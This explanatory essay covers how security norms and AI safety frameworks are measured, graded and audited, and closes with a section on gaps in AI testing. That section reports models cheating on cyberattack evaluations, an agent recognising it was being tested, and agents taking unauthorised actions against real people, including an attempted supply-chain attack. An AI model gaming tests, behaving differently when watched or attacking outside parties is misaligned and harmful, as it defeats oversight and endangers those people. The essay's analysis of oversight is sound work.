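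Insurers and software companies have better data, because they can see who was attacked. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft estimated a reduction of more than 99 percent in the risk of a business account being taken over when it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The same year the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication widely were only 1.4 times less likely to have had an incident.

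Both figures could be right, since Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. An attacker who can't get into 999 protected accounts may still get in through one unprotected account or a software flaw that bypasses the login page. A buyer who takes "99 percent" to mean 99 percent fewer breaches will be disappointed. Microsoft also sells the login service it studied.

Automated hardening had the strongest link to fewer claims of any precaution in Marsh McLennan's data. It uses software to apply secure settings to every machine, and companies that used it were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident. That fits the experience with cloud defaults, which also work without anyone having to remember them. British officials report a larger difference for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions, whose holders make 92 percent fewer insurance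 claims.

### Why the figures mislead

Because these comparisons are not experiments, several biases distort them. A company that applies for a certificate probably takes other precautions too, so the certificate gets credit for their effects. Insurers often refuse customers who lack basic controls, so they have no claims data on the companies that most need comparing. Companies fill in the questionnaires themselves and have a reason to answer yes. Companies with good monitoring also discover break-ins that careless ones miss, which can make them look less secure.

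Differences in exposure to attack can even reverse the result. Suppose a precaution halves everyone's risk, and banks are attacked far more often than bakeries.

| | With the precaution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 900 companies, 180 breaches (20%) | 100 companies, 40 breaches (40%) |
| Bakeries | 100 companies, 5 breaches (5%) | 900 companies, 90 breaches (10%) |
| All companies | 1,000 companies, 185 breaches (18.5%) | 1,000 companies, 130 breaches (13%) |

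In the bottom row, the precaution appears to cause breaches. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a research review by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, found this mistake in real studies, some of which linked higher security spending or more software updates to more breaches. Studies that accounted for each company's exposure and measured its security in several ways found that security did help.

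An experiment avoids most of the problems of judging whether a norm works. Researchers at UC San Diego Health randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training against phishing, or to none, and sent them ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months. Trained staff fell for the emails less often than untrained staff, but the difference was under two percentage points. Many security rules require this sort of training, so a norm can be specific, widely adopted and audited and still achieve very little.

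Phishing defenses are easy to test because failures are common and a simulated attack does no harm. Nobody can compare the number of AI-assisted biological attacks with and without a safety framework, so evidence that a framework works has to come from earlier steps, such as how often skilled testers get past a safeguard, how quickly the company notices, and how many near misses it records.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

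Because outcome data are missing, reviewers of AI companies have mostly graded documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team behind it worked at SaferAI, a non-profit.

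The team scored companies from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A passing mention earned 10 percent, a partial answer 25 and a moderately detailed one 50. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact sentence it disputes.

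| Part of the framework | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall scores weight the four parts equally, so a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4, or about 54 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

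Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt these roles now, yet seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. Limits on acceptable risk are harder to set, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and none described a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

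The grades show whether a company has made a promise, but little about its quality. A company can earn full marks for a threshold set too high to matter. Ambitious promises may also demand little of weaker developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the team counted as leading developers. One of those companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall. The team disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, but SaferAI was still partly grading its own advice.

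The scores are also ageing. The team graded the version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its promise to pause.

### Grading what companies do and disclose

In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined whether the 16 signatories had kept their eight promises from 2023. They turned each promise into a checklist and looked for public evidence of compliance. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

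A zero there means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The company may still have some, since it has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. The study is more reliable on promises that a company can only keep in public, such as publishing reports on its models' abilities.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. Some of the fall reflects new companies and new indicators, so the last two averages aren't fully comparable. The five Frontier Model Forum members in that edition finished in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies avoid embarrassment but have little reason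 to lead.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. It gathers evidence on each company and asks outside experts to give letter grades. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic's C was the highest grade among six companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic led in five. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the panel again found the whole industry weak on threats to human survival.

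| Review | What it grades | Companies | Best | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Promises in safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Average just over half |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure | 13 | IBM, 95 of 100 | Average 40 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Six areas of safety practice | 9 | Anthropic | Weak on threats to survival |

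A company's standing can therefore depend on which review a reader consults. Stelling and colleagues' review gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, whereas the independent scorecard AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted safety research, and Google DeepMind does far more of it than Meta.

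Neither ranking is wrong. The grades for promises show what a company could be held to. Judging which company takes safety seriously requires the wider reviews, which depend more on the reviewers' opinions. Small differences between companies mean little in either ranking.

### When conduct and text differ

Grading a company's written policy can't show whether the company follows it. A careful company with a short policy will score worse than a careless one with a well-written policy. In the few cases where outsiders could compare policy with practice, the results were mixed.

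xAI's conduct fell short of its text. Its framework promised to share test results, but the company published Grok 4's model card weeks late. The draft of the framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's cybersecurity results were above the draft's thresholds, and the final version, which came out in August, no longer had them. xAI also replaced a promise of outside testing for its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. Someone who read only the final text would never know that a model had passed the old limits.

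In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI followed their own written frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how new models crossed thresholds related to weapons and triggered stronger protections. Both companies accepted these protections even though they block some legitimate users and take staff to run. The written frameworks probably helped by settling in advance what would happen.

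Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, although its written policy did not require it to. A grader working from that document would have lowered the company's mark in February for deleting its promise to pause, and would have had no reason to raise the mark in November.

These cases became known because they involved public releases or announcements. Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow their rules for models that only their own staff use.

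### What an external audit adds

In an external audit, an outside party with access to non-public evidence checks a company's claims and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for one. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions, because a safe model can still do harm in a badly run company. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

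The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with greater access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
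| AAL-3 | More again, with still less taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

A developer might say that its classifiers block questions about weapons. At the lowest level of audit, an auditor might attack the released model and confirm that the classifiers usually work. At the next level, the auditor might also read the records of past failures, interview the staff who run the classifiers, and find out whether employees use a version without them. Both auditors could honestly report that the safeguard works, so a buyer or regulator needs to know the level of the audit as well as its result.

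Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions. They would protect secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few people, on the company's premises. They also want an audit to expire when its assumptions stop holding, because a developer can update a model the week after the auditor leaves.

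It is hard for auditors to be independent because the company they audit usually pays them. The plan asks auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Using outside auditors is not enough, since DigiNotar had passed its outside audits.

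### Who audits the auditors, and how many there are

Nobody yet accredits auditors of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. They would model the body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accountants had approved the books of companies such as Enron. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the 40-odd people who signed the plan work for organisations that could sell or carry out audits, including Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. These signatories know the work well, but they also stand to gain from a rule that requires audits.

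Without accreditation there is no official count of capable auditors. Only a few organisations have tested leading models with developers' cooperation, chiefly METR, Apollo Research, some specialist security firms and the government institutes. By the plan's own measure, nobody had gone beyond AAL-1 by January 2026. METR's November review of Anthropic may come close to AAL-2 on one risk. Large accounting and certification firms have far more staff, but most of those staff have never tested a model for dangerous abilities. The six companies that signed the White House accord have to find auditors by the end of December and will be competing for the same few people.

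Auditors could also work inside a company for longer periods. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised to host "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release, through the same kind of connection customers use. An embedded evaluator could see how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. GovAI wants continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every three months, and an agreed way to raise an alarm.

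Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that each developer state specific safety claims for the evaluators to try to verify or disprove. Readers could then judge the public report more easily, because they could see which claims had failed. Evaluators should probably rotate, since those who work beside a company's staff for months may start to think like them.

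OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes a full safety case as a goal. The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who complained that AI developers write the safety case only when a model is ready to release. They also criticised the reasoning. In one example, the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough. An auditor should check for that argument.

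Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but most depend on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since 2023 and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed this lack of power and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British law. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

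### Gaps in the tests

An audit's quality depends on the tests it uses. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that AI had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models. It argued that risks now emerge during development, before the usual tests for release. AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and plans to develop them with companies. The guidance is voluntary, but AISI hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

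Tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. In July 2026 researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated in every one of its evaluations of cyberattack ability. Finding the answer without doing the task inflates a model's score. Scores can also be too low because testers normally limit how much computing power an agent may use. AISI found that raising the limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A company could stay below its own threshold by stopping its tests early. A useful threshold should therefore state the computing budget for the test and require someone to check the agent's records for cheating.

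Models can also recognise a test. In April AISI put an agent in a sealed environment, and the agent worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine AISI evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In one case Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI published an incident report, described the security changes it had made on 1 October, and later examined why the model had behaved that way. Anyone hiring an outside auditor should ask how it will contain the models it tests.

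Public institutes are beginning to agree on methods. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union had finished its first joint guidance on evaluations.
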